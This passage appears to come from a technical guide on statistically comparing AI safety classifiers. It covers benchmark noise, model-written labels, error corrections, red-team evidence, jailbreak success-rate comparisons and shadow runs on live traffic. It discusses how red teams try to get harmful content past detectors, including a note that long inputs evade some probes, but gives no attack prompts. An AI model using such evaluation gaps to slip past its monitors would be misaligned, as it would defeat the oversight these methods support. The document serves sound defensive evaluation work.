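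Its headline score is the average F1 on WildGuardTest (1,699 prompts), ToxicChat (5,083) and XSTest (450), weighted equally. This average is less precise than the total of 7,232 prompts suggests, because XSTest has only 200 unsafe prompts and ToxicChat about 360, yet each set counts for a third of the score. For a detector with an F1 of about 0.9 on WildGuardTest and XSTest and 0.75 on ToxicChat, a rough calculation gives an interval of ±1.6 points for the average. A one-point gap between detectors ranked next to each other could easily be due to chance, unless they make nearly the same errors.

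The choice of average can also change how detectors rank. Suppose one detector scores 0.95, 0.95 and 0.50 on three test sets and another scores 0.78 on all of them. The first ranks higher by ordinary average, 0.80 to 0.78, but lower by harmonic mean, 0.73 to 0.78, because the harmonic mean gives more weight to low scores. HiveTrace, which runs a public leaderboard of detectors, uses harmonic means within each group of test sets. It publishes neither sample sizes nor intervals, and cautions that small differences in rank may not be statistically significant.

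### Why the rankings disagree

Four detectors appear in both of the academic comparisons. The false-positive figures here come from Young's accuracy on harmless prompts and from Harsh and colleagues' recall and precision:

| Detector | Recall, Young | Recall, Harsh and colleagues | Harmless items misjudged, Young | Harmless items misjudged, Harsh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 45% | 77% | 10% | 31% |
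| WildGuard 7B | 78% | 74% | 8% | 33% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 77% | 69% | 12% | 25% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 45% | 45% | 6% | 12% |

Nemotron ranks joint last in one study and first in the other. Both studies have hundreds of harmful items, so sampling error can't explain the 32-point difference in its recall.

The software around a detector may explain some of it. Young's program had to turn each detector's written reply into a verdict, and in tests with different instruction templates it couldn't interpret 13% to 21% of Nemotron's replies. Young reports that Granite Guardian 3.2 5B caught 50% of harmful prompts and allowed only 12.5%, so the remaining 38% or so apparently got no readable verdict. If an operator's system blocked everything without a clear verdict, this detector's effective recall would be about 87%. Changing only the template moved ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy from 49% to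 69%, while Qwen3Guard's stayed within one point.

Detectors also enforce different policies. In *GuardSet-X*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) criticize many test sets for using ad hoc lists of risks that aren't based on standard safety policies. Harsh and colleagues counted profanity as unsafe and left out cybercrime and weapons. Llama Guard 4 covers 14 categories of hazard, none of them profanity. It caught 81% of the violent samples but 12% of the profane ones, so many of its misses are content its developers never meant it to flag. Policy differences are a less likely explanation for the misses of gpt-oss-safeguard, which received written policies for the study's categories and still caught only 37% of the violent samples.

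Artificial Analysis had the same problem with detectors that need a policy from the user. It gave ShieldGemma a single guideline broader than the four categories Google advertises. Other detectors used their built-in categories, so the comparison partly measures how well each policy matches the labels.

Thresholds also differ, and the same threshold can produce different error rates on different data. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared nine detectors' confidence with how often they were right. WildGuard had the smallest average gap on prompts, 14 points, but its gap ranged from 4 points on one test set to 34 on another. On one set, most of its confidence scores were above 90%. An operator therefore can't choose a threshold on a public test set and expect the same error rates on its own traffic.

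The top-ranked classifier varies by test set. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that the company's Granite Guardian models took the top four places on GuardBench, a collection of 40 data sets, with scores of 85% and 86%. The best detector from Nvidia or Meta scored 82%. But Granite Guardian came fifth in the ranking by Harsh and colleagues.

*Benchmarks & Model Cards*, documentation from Mozilla.ai, states that two scores are comparable only if they share the same data set version, label mapping, metric, threshold policy and testing software. By that rule, the three public comparisons cannot be combined into one ranking. An operator can still use them to choose which detectors to test on its own data.

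### When the labels are wrong

All these scores are calculated as if the reference labels were correct. If labellers misjudge 1% of items at random in a set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless messages, measured recall falls only slightly, from 90% to 89.1% for the incumbent and from 93% to 92.1% for the candidate.

The same error rate makes a random sample of live traffic useless for comparing recall. Among the running example's 1,000,000 daily messages, the labellers correctly mark 99 of the 100 harmful ones. They also mark about 9,999 harmless ones as harmful, so 99% of the messages labelled harmful are harmless. The incumbent flags about 139 of these 10,098 messages and the candidate about 122, giving measured recalls of 1.4% and 1.2%. The incumbent appears better because it raises more false alarms. Labelling more traffic would narrow the confidence intervals without correcting the bias.

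Having a second labeller check every message labelled harmful helps, but not enough. If the second labeller is also wrong 1% of the time, independently of the first, about 100 harmless messages remain alongside 98 harmful ones. A third such check would leave about one harmless message. In practice the errors won't be independent, because ambiguous messages tend to confuse all labellers.

Agreement between labellers doesn't show that their labels are correct. Young's annotators agreed closely on the new prompts, with a kappa of 0.89. But one of the paper's examples of these prompts asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, and many operators would want a detector to allow that question.

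### Labels written by models

About 85% of the labels in the set of 79,331 samples came from Perspective. Harsh and colleagues labelled a snippet unsafe if its highest Perspective score was above 0.5, so recall on the Perspective-labelled samples measures agreement with Perspective.

The counts at different cut-offs show that 56% of the samples labelled by Perspective scored between 0.4 and 0.6, so many of the labels were close calls. Raising the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7 reduces the share of the whole set labelled unsafe from 91% to 24%. It also raises Qwen Guard's measured recall from 71% to 92%, with no change to Qwen Guard itself. The top three detectors stay the same, but PoliteGuard, which was built to recognise impolite text, falls from fourth to tenth.

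Each score was also an average over a prompt and its continuation, although the researchers say they tested the detectors only on prompts. Some labels may therefore depend on text that the detectors never saw.

Labels from a model are most dangerous when the model makes the same mistakes as one of the detectors. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 harmful messages, the incumbent catches 900 and the candidate 930, with 40 caught only by the incumbent and 70 only by the candidate. If the labelling model resembles the incumbent, it might wrongly mark as harmless 50 of the 70 messages that only the candidate catches, which is an error on only 5% of the harmful messages. Of the 950 messages still labelled harmful, the incumbent catches 900 (94.7%) and the candidate 880 (92.6%). McNemar's test on the remaining disagreements, 40 to 20, then significantly favours the worse detector.

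### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If testers know how often a labeller errs, they can correct an estimate of how much content is harmful. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the usual correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. The share of items a labeller marks as harmful includes both correct and mistaken labels:

observed share = true share × recall + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

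Here recall and the false-positive rate belong to the labeller. Solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed share − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

Suppose the candidate passes 5,000 messages from a high-risk part of the service, and a labelling model with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate marks 400 of them (8%) as harmful. Corrected for the labelling model's errors, the harmful share is (8 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5), or 3.5%, so the candidate missed about 176 harmful messages, not 400.

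The two error rates are also estimates. Testers get them from a calibration set, a smaller group of items that people have also labelled. If the 5% came from 10 mistakes on 200 harmless items, its Wilson interval runs from 2.7% to 9.0%. At 2.7% the corrected share would be 6.1%, and at 9.0% it would be negative. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) combines the correction with a confidence interval and a method for choosing a calibration set that narrows the interval.

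A share can't be negative, so testers usually replace a negative estimate with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this when using a model to count similar pairs of comments in scientific reviews. In calibration, the model wrongly marked 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs as similar, so the corrected share is negative whenever the model marks fewer than 3.2% of pairs as similar. The researchers applied this correction to 65,704 pairs, but the model's true rate of false matches could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. Their confidence interval accounts for this uncertainty by resampling the calibration results as well as the reviewed papers.

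For rare harm, the correction requires knowing the labeller's error rates more precisely than is practical. At a prevalence of 0.01%, a labeller with a recall of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1% marks about 1.01% of messages as harmful. If testers know both rates exactly, the formula recovers the 0.01%. But if the false-positive rate is actually 1.1% and they assume 1%, the corrected figure is 0.11%, eleven times too high. To measure a 1% false-positive rate to within 0.001 percentage points, they would need to check about 380 million harmless messages by hand.

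A weak labeller makes the formula's estimate imprecise at any prevalence, because the formula divides by the labeller's recall minus its false-positive rate. If recall is 60% and the false-positive rate is 50%, the formula divides by 0.1, which multiplies every sampling error by ten. If the two rates are equal, the formula divides by zero.

Corrected shares can also rank the two classifiers wrongly. Suppose 5% of the messages the incumbent passes are harmful, and 6% of those the candidate passes. The labeller's false-positive rate is 2% on both groups, but its recall is 90% on the incumbent's misses and only 60% on the candidate's, perhaps because the labeller resembles the candidate. It marks 6.4% of the incumbent's passed messages as harmful and 5.5% of the candidate's. If testers assume a recall of 90% for both, the corrected shares are 5.0% and 4.0%, and the candidate looks better.

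*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports such a reversal with real data. Two chatbots answered exam questions, and other models graded the answers. On biology questions, one grader's recall minus its false-positive rate was 0.09 for one chatbot's answers and 0.38 for the other's. When Fiedler used one calibration for both chatbots, the corrected estimate was in the wrong direction with high statistical confidence. In a simulation with a large enough mismatch, the corrected estimate was worse than the uncorrected one.

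Fiedler recommends checking the labeller separately on each system before sharing a calibration. For an operator, that means having people label some of the messages each detector passes. An alternative method, PPI++, uses these labels more directly:

estimate = human-labelled share + λ × (model-labelled share in the large sample − model-labelled share in the human-labelled sample)

The weight λ depends on how useful the model's labels are. If they are nearly useless, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies on the human labels. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ intervals kept close to 95% coverage even when the grader was weak. But PPI++ needs a separate human-labelled sample for each system, so using model-written labels saves much less human labelling.

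### Short inputs and long ones

Even with correct labels, a test set can't measure errors on the kinds of input it leaves out. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a January 2026 study from Google, tests probes of the model's internal activations. It compares their errors on short requests related to cyberattacks with their errors on synthetic inputs, most of which were around 900,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). The researchers set the thresholds using only short inputs.

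| Probe | Misses, short | Misses, long | False positives, short | False positives, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
| Probe Google selected | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |

The three probes look similar on short inputs. The attention probe takes a weighted average over the tokens, so a few harmful ones can have little effect on the score of a long input. The MultiMax probe uses the highest-scoring tokens instead, and a very long harmless input will probably contain more tokens that score high by chance. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

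When the attention probe was not trained on long inputs, it missed 88% of long attacks. It still ranked ninth of 16 detectors on overall test score, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, so that score did little to reveal the problem. Training the probe on long inputs reduced its misses on them to 1.3% but made training 22 times as expensive.

The researchers caution that many results have wide error bars and that some labels may be wrong. They found clear evidence that the selected probe beats older designs, but couldn't tell which of the best new ones performed better. Their significance tests resampled training runs with different random starting points, which accounts for chance variation in training but not in which prompts ended up in the test set.

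The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 431 short attacks and 231 long ones. If so, the 95% confidence intervals for the attention probe's miss rate are roughly 7% to 13% on short attacks and 83% to 92% on long ones. A couple of hundred long attacks were more than enough to show that the probe misses most of them.

A larger test set narrows the confidence interval but does not correct bias in the choice of items. If a tenth of the attacks on a service were long, the attention probe would miss about 18% of all attacks. Testing it on 43,100 short attacks with the same results would give an interval of 9.7% to 10.3% for the miss rate, so more short examples would not reveal the higher rate.

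## Evidence from adversarial testing

A labelled test set contains only attacks that people have already thought of. Operators look for others with a red team, a group of people or programs that tries to get harmful content past a safeguard and adapts its attempts to the results. Any attempt that succeeds exposes a weakness that the detector's developers can study. If none succeeds, the detector may be strong, or the team may have been unskilled, short of time or unlucky. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a red team's failure to find risks does not imply that the risks are low. It adds that the outcome can depend on the team's members, their instructions and the number of rounds of attack.

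A red team also measures only misses, so a detector that flags every message would defeat it.

### The likelihood ratio of a clean result

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result, a test with no harmful outputs, should change someone's mind about an AI model. The calculation compares two hypotheses. Either the model gives harmful output on a share p of test prompts, which is unacceptable, or it does so on a smaller share rp, which is acceptable. Kaur mostly sets r at 0.5. With n independent prompts, the probability of a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ for the unacceptable model and (1 − rp)ⁿ for the acceptable one. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

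Λ = ((1 − p) ÷ (1 − rp))ⁿ

Multiplying the pre-test odds that the model is unacceptable by the likelihood ratio Λ gives the post-test odds. The test provides no evidence if Λ is 1 and strong evidence of safety if Λ is near 0.

AdvBench, a widely used collection, has 520 harmful requests. If the unacceptable model's harm rate is 1% and the acceptable model's is 0.5%, a clean result on AdvBench has a likelihood ratio of 0.073 and cuts the odds that the model is unacceptable about 14-fold. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, both models would probably pass, and the ratio is 0.77. Someone who started at even odds would still see a 44% chance that the model is unacceptable.

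For small p, ln Λ is roughly −np(1 − r). Requiring Λ to be no larger than a threshold τ therefore gives

n ≥ −ln τ ÷ (p(1 − r))

Kaur's exact figures for r = 0.5 are:

| Reduction in the odds | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times (τ = 0.5) | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| 10 times (τ = 0.1) | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| 100 times (τ = 0.01) | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

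The same formula gives the lowest harm rate that a test can deal with. If N is the largest number of independent prompts anyone could afford to run, then

lowest rate ≈ −ln τ ÷ (N(1 − r))

With N at 100,000 and τ at 0.5, this rate is about 0.0014%, or 1 in 72,000. Below it, 100,000 prompts with no harmful outputs would not halve the odds. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular kind of harm is this rare, since the true rates are disputed and mostly unmeasured. If one is, a bigger set of prompts won't help, and the case for safety needs other evidence.

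The table shows how strong the evidence from a clean result is, but not how likely a clean result is. With 915 prompts, an acceptable model with a harm rate of 0.5% has only a 1% chance of a clean result. It will typically produce four or five harmful outputs, and each one doubles the odds that the model is unacceptable. Overall, the test then reduces those odds about sixfold with four harmful outputs or threefold with five, compared with a hundredfold for a clean result.

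### How strong the evidence has to be

Kaur derives the threshold τ from two judgements. One is L, the cost of deploying an unacceptable model divided by the cost of delaying an acceptable one. The other is O₀, the odds before the test that the model is unacceptable. Deployment has the lower expected cost if the odds after the test are at most 1/L. Those odds are O₀ × Λ, so

τ = 1 ÷ (L × O₀)

L compares two decisions about a whole system, so it is different from the earlier ratio, which compares the harm from one miss with the harm from one false flag.

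If a bad deployment is 100 times as bad as a needless delay and the odds that the model is acceptable start out even, τ is 0.01. At a harm rate of 1%, that requires 915 clean prompts. Someone who starts out 90% confident that the model is acceptable needs only 478, while someone who starts out 90% confident that it is unacceptable needs about 1,350. The formula shows how much of their disagreement comes from their beliefs before the test, but it can't determine which of them is right.

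### Eight suites, few of them large enough

Kaur also estimated the power of eight published test suites to detect a drop in a model's harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Each estimate came from 8,000 simulated comparisons, with a one-sided test at the 5% level.

| Suite | Prompts | Power |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% |

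Reaching 80% power takes about 3,700 prompts per model, or 4,670 with a two-sided test. When the starting harm rate was 8% instead of 1%, half the suites had enough power.

Kaur acknowledges that some of these comparisons are artificial. The 250 XSTest prompts are safe and measure needless refusals, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. The harm rates are assumptions based on sparse published estimates, so the exact percentages matter less than the general pattern. The simulation also treats the two models' results as separate samples, although testers normally give both models the same prompts. In the best case, where the safer model never fails on a prompt that the other handles correctly, an exact paired test would need about 1,350 prompts, still more than twice as many as AdvBench contains.

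### From a model's harm rate to a detector's miss rate

These figures all describe how often a model produces harmful output. The formulas work for any proportion, so p can also be the share of harmful messages that a detector misses, but its likely values are then different, since many detectors miss far more than 1%. If a detector misses none of 43 independent harmful messages, the odds that its miss rate is 10% rather than 5% fall tenfold. Comparing two detectors with those miss rates at 80% power takes about 430 messages per detector, so AdvBench would be large enough. Its 22.6% power is for detecting a drop in the miss rate from 1% to 0.5%.

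The drop from 10% to 7% in the running example is much smaller than a halving, so testing the detectors on separate samples still requires the 1,356 harmful messages per detector calculated earlier.

Comparing two detectors can take many more prompts if testers score the whole system's harmful answers instead of recording which prompts each detector flags. Suppose a chatbot sits behind the detector and gives a harmful answer to one in ten of the harmful prompts that reach it. The whole system's harm rate is then 1% with the incumbent and 0.7% with the candidate. Distinguishing those rates takes about 14,700 prompts per detector, roughly 11 times as many as testers need when they record only the flags.

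The miss rate also depends on which attacks the test set contains. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the test prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the test prompts resemble real attacks.

### One campaign is one trial

A skilled attacker uses each response to decide what to try next. The attempts are neither independent nor alike, so they don't count as separate trials in the formulas. Kaur instead counts the whole campaign as one trial, whether it contains ten prompts or a thousand. A second trial starts again with a different operator or random seed and no information from the first campaign.

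The result depends heavily on whether prompts or campaigns are counted as trials. Suppose five independent campaigns of 100 prompts each fail to get anything past the candidate classifier. The correct count is five trials with no successes, which gives a 95% upper bound of 45% on the chance that another such campaign succeeds. Bringing that bound below 5% would take 59 campaigns, all unsuccessful. Counting the prompts as 500 separate trials would make the miss rate appear to be below 0.6%.

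Published results often leave the unit unclear. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses, so readers can calculate the rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which is what users experience. In a preliminary review of nine documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers for both harmful outcomes and trials.

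### Positive controls

A failed campaign is evidence of a strong detector only if the same team would probably have beaten a weak one. If q₁ is the team's chance of beating an unacceptable detector and q₀ its chance of beating an acceptable one, the likelihood ratio for n failed campaigns is

Λ = ((1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀))ⁿ

Suppose a team beats unacceptable detectors 90% of the time and acceptable ones 10% of the time. A single failure cuts the odds ninefold, as much as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. Another team beats unacceptable detectors just as often but also beats acceptable ones 85% of the time. Five failures in a row by that team cut the odds less than eightfold. Both teams could advertise a 90% success rate, so the success rate alone can't show how much a failure is worth. (These rates are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements of real teams.)

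To measure q₁, testers need a positive control, which is a system known to be weak. The same team must test it with the same time and tools. This control serves the same purpose as the old, weaker detector that an operator can add to a non-inferiority test.

One success against the control isn't enough. Even if the team beats it in all five of five campaigns, the 95% lower bound on q₁ is only 55%. With q₀ at 10%, a failure against the candidate might then do no more than halve the odds. Raising the lower bound above 90% would take 29 successes in 29 campaigns. The control also has to be weak in a relevant way, because a detector that any beginner can beat will make every team look skilled.

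Kaur considers q₀ even harder to estimate, because doing so requires a detector that the operator already knows is acceptable. A cautious operator can use a high guess for q₀, which makes the evidence look weaker. Kaur also concedes that the mathematics is elementary and that the limit on rare harms would shift if adaptive attackers could find rare failures much more efficiently than the formula's 1/p scaling implies.

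### Forecasting failures that the test did not contain

Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have tried to predict rare failures from tests in which none occurred. Because a chatbot can answer the same query differently each time, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a single reply shows the harmful behaviour. This chance may be one in a million, but testers can sometimes calculate it from the model's output probabilities without seeing a harmful reply.

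The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly as that score rises. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000,000 and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The tenfold increase in queries divides −ln p by 1.5, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the trend is a straight line on log-log axes, each further tenfold increase divides it by 1.5 again. The forecast probability is then about 1 in 460 for the worst query in 10,000 and 1 in 60 for the worst in 100,000.

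In their main tests, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst score among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. A model wrote the queries, which were requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. On average, it was off by a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten), compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The researchers also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output among up to 500,000 queries.

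In most of these tests, "harmful output" meant one particular sentence, because its probability is easy to compute. Measuring the chance of any harmful reply usually means sampling thousands of replies. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced that number by sampling from a deliberately less safe version of the model. They then weighted each reply by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

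The forecast has two main weaknesses. The line may bend beyond the range of the test, and the test may lack a rare kind of query that causes the worst failures. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models, which is the dangerous direction for an error. At the deployment size where each model's forecast did worst, the typical true value was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. The test was harsh, however, with only 44 prompts to fit the line.

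Jones and colleagues assumed that test queries and live queries come from the same source, and they didn't test attackers who adapt. An operator could try a similar forecast on a detector by measuring how far each harmful message scores above the threshold and extrapolating to the lowest score among many more messages. None of these studies tried that, so the operator would first have to check such forecasts against a larger labelled set. Even then, the forecasts would apply better to ordinary harmful messages than to those from a determined attacker.

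### When attack success rates can be compared

Red teams often summarise their work as an attack success rate, the share of their goals that they achieved. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that comparing such rates, for example the candidate's with the incumbent's from last year, is often meaningless, however large the samples. For a comparison to be meaningful, both rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing and measure them accurately.

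Studies often compare attack success rates that are based on different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study that reported success rates of 89% for one attack method and 31% for another. The first figure came from choosing the most promising of 392 replies to each request, and the second came from a single reply. A request with a 1% chance of success per reply has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

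Extra attempts could easily reverse the comparison in the running example. Suppose testers make one attempt at each goal against the incumbent, and 10% succeed. Against the candidate, they make ten attempts at each goal, each with an independent 7% chance of success. They will achieve about 52% of their goals, so the candidate will look about five times worse although it is the better detector. Even when both classifiers face the same number of attempts per goal, the ranking can depend on that number. Angell and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful replies to fewer queries than Qwen2.5 7B when they sampled few replies per query, but to more queries when they sampled about 1,000.

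The judge, the person or model that decides whether an attack succeeded, can distort a comparison if its error rates differ between systems, just as a labelling model can. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half the attacks on each of two systems succeed, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's outputs correctly. The measured success rate is 46% for one system if the judge recognises 76% of successes and counts 16% of failures as successes. It is 60% for the other if the judge recognises 90% of successes and counts 30% of failures as successes.

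In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 264 harmful prompts, both as written and after altering them with known attacks. The attacks raised the share of unsafe replies by 7.6 percentage points, compared with 19.8 in an earlier version of the benchmark. The researchers warn against reading the smaller increase as an improvement in safety, because the models, prompts, attacks and judge had all changed.

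Maple and colleagues' automated judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones in a set that people had also labelled. It marked only 18.7% of all replies to the attacks as unsafe, but with that false-flag rate it should have marked about 37.9% even if every reply had been safe. The Rogan-Gladen correction would give an unsafe share of about −42%, which is impossible. The judge's error rates on the labelled replies therefore can't apply to the benchmark as a whole, perhaps because the labelled set contained fewer plain refusals. Maple and colleagues caution against treating the absolute rates as precise, although they consider the judge stable enough for relative grades.

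Reusing attacks can also bias a comparison. Maple and colleagues meant to exclude any model that had helped create the attacks, since those attacks might work unusually well against it, but later found that they had included one. The same bias arises if an operator tests the candidate only on messages that the incumbent missed. In the earlier table of 100 harmful messages, the incumbent missed ten, and the candidate catches seven of them. On those ten alone, the candidate's recall is 70%, but the incumbent's is zero by definition, so almost any new detector would score higher. The test also leaves out the four messages that only the incumbent catches.

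A fair comparison needs fresh campaigns against both detectors, with the same goals, time and rules for success, and with teams assigned at random. If campaigns beat the incumbent half the time and the candidate a quarter of the time, the comparison needs about 58 campaigns against each to detect the difference with 80% power.

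## Evidence from live traffic: running both detectors side by side

Test sets and red teams use messages that somebody chose or wrote for the purpose. To see how the candidate handles real traffic, an operator can use a shadow run, in which both detectors check every live message. The incumbent's verdict decides what happens to the message, and the system only records the candidate's, so a bad candidate does no damage during the trial. The operator pays for the extra computation and for people to label some of the results.

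### Four groups of messages

Two detectors sort traffic into four groups. Suppose that in the running example they both flag the same 2,500 messages each day, and that the 100 harmful messages fall as they did in the earlier two-by-two table:

| Flagged by | Messages a day | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2,500 | 86 | 2,414 |
| Incumbent only | 2,590 | 4 | 2,586 |
| Candidate only | 593 | 7 | 586 |
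| Neither | 994,317 | 3 | 994,314 |

The operator can count the messages in each group from its logs. It has to label them to find out how many are harmful, and the last group is far too large to label.

The comparison doesn't need that group. Let a be the number of harmful messages that both detectors flag, b the number that only the incumbent flags and c the number that only the candidate flags. Then

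difference in harm caught = (a + c) − (a + b) = c − b

Messages that both detectors flag cancel out, and messages that neither flags don't affect the difference. Here the candidate catches 7 − 4 = 3 more harmful messages a day. For harmless messages, the difference is 586 − 2,586 = −2,000, or 2,000 fewer false flags a day.

Arthur Schatzkin and colleagues worked this out for medical screening in 1987. Doctors can't biopsy thousands of apparently healthy people, but they can compare two tests by giving both to everyone and following up anyone who is positive on at least one. *Screening for Cervical Cancer Precursors With p16/Ki-67 Dual-Stained Cytology* describes a trial that used this design to compare three screening tests. The researchers expected 0.8% of participants to have the disease and three-quarters of those referred to attend follow-up. They calculated that just over 25,500 participants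 would give 90% power to detect a rise in sensitivity (the medical term for recall) from 60% to 80%. Only about 150 of them would both have the disease and attend follow-up.

According to *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests*, the last stage of testing in medicine is more often a large trial in which each person receives only one randomly chosen test. With software, the operator can easily run both detectors on every item, and so gets the advantages of comparing them on the same items without asking anything of its users.

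### Ten days of disagreements

The detectors disagree on 3,183 messages in one day's traffic. Labelling them at 30 seconds each takes about 27 hours. But only 11 of them are harmful, and 11 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least as uneven as 7 to 4 more than half the time.

After ten days there are about 31,800 disagreements, 110 of them harmful. The expected split is 70 to 40, which would be unlikely to arise by chance. Labelling all the disagreements takes about 265 hours. Labelling all the traffic from those ten days would take 83,000 hours, as calculated earlier, which is more than 300 times as long.

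An approximate 95% interval for the candidate's extra catches is

(c − b) ± 1.96 × √(c + b)

For a split of 70 to 40, the interval for the difference runs from 9 to 51 messages over the ten days, or about one to five a day. It doesn't depend on the total number of harmful messages on the service. The operator can also plan the run without predicting that total, by continuing until reviewers have found about 105 harmful disagreements, the number the earlier formula requires for a 7 to 4 split.

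That number holds only if messages are independent. If some users send the same threat many times, the operator should count accounts or distinct texts instead, or apply a design effect. The operator should also run the comparison for whole weeks, because messages may differ by day of the week.

Even when there are few messages to label, labelling errors can make the worse detector look better. Suppose reviewers misjudge 1% of messages. In one day's disagreements, they would wrongly mark as harmful about 26 harmless messages that only the incumbent flagged, but only about 6 from the much smaller group that only the candidate flagged. They would then count about 30 harmful messages for the incumbent and 13 for the candidate, so the incumbent, which is the worse detector, would appear to catch 17 more a day. A longer run would make this wrong result look more certain.

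A second reviewer can fix this with little extra work by checking the 43 or so messages a day that the first marked as harmful. If the two reviewers' mistakes are independent, the counts return to about 4 and 7. A specialist can settle the hardest cases. Reviewers should also see the two groups shuffled together, with no sign of which detector flagged each message, because someone who wants the new detector to succeed may judge its flags more generously.

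### Relative recall

Many managers will want to know how large three extra catches are compared with what the incumbent already catches. If reviewers also label the shared flags, the operator can calculate

relative recall = (a + c) ÷ (a + b)

This is the candidate's recall divided by the incumbent's. Each recall has the total number of harmful messages as its denominator, so the unknown total cancels. In the example the ratio is 93 ÷ 90, or 1.033. The standard error of its logarithm is approximately

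√((b + c) ÷ ((a + b)(a + c)))

With ten days of labels, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 1.010 to 1.057, so the candidate catches between 1% and 6% more than the incumbent.

Labelling one in ten of the 25,000 shared flags from those ten days is usually enough. The shared flags affect only the denominator of the estimated gain, and a 10% error in their harmful count would move the estimate from 3.3% to between 3.0% and 3.7%.

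An operator can also write its non-inferiority margin as a ratio, for example by requiring the candidate to catch at least 98% as much harm as the incumbent. Because recall can't exceed 100%, a candidate that meets this requirement has recall at most 2 percentage points below the incumbent's, however much harm the traffic contains.

### Harm that neither detector flags

The total number of harmful messages is unknown because it includes messages that both detectors miss. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives a medical example. Of 82 patients who had two kinds of scan for lung cancer, 61 were positive on at least one and had a biopsy. The other 21 had no biopsy, and any number of them might have had cancer, so the data can't give the sensitivity of either scan. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains that this distortion,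 called verification bias, arises because people with positive results are more likely to get the definitive test.

An operator could label a random sample of unflagged messages. Suppose reviewers check 10,000 and find nothing harmful. By the rule of three, up to 0.03% of unflagged messages could still be harmful. That is about 300 messages a day, three times the total assumed in the running example.

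| Harmful messages a day that neither flags | Incumbent's recall | Candidate's recall | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (the running example) | 90% | 93% | 1.033 |
| 50 | 61% | 63% | 1.033 |
| 298 (the upper bound) | 23% | 24% | 1.033 |

All three rows are consistent with everything the operator has observed, including the clean sample of 10,000. The candidate is the better detector in every row, but in the bottom row both detectors miss most of the harm.

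Lowering the bound to ten a day would require about 298,000 labelled messages with no harm among them. Even if only three unflagged messages a day are harmful, a sample that large would more likely than not contain one. A shadow run can therefore support a claim that the candidate is better or no worse than the current classifier, but showing that it is good enough requires a labelled collection of harmful items.

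The cervical cancer researchers did report absolute figures. They reasoned that after three negative tests the probability of disease was close to zero. That may be reasonable for three good medical tests, but an operator can't safely make the same assumption about unflagged messages. If 1 in 100,000 of them is harmful, that is ten a day, as many as the incumbent is supposed to miss in total.

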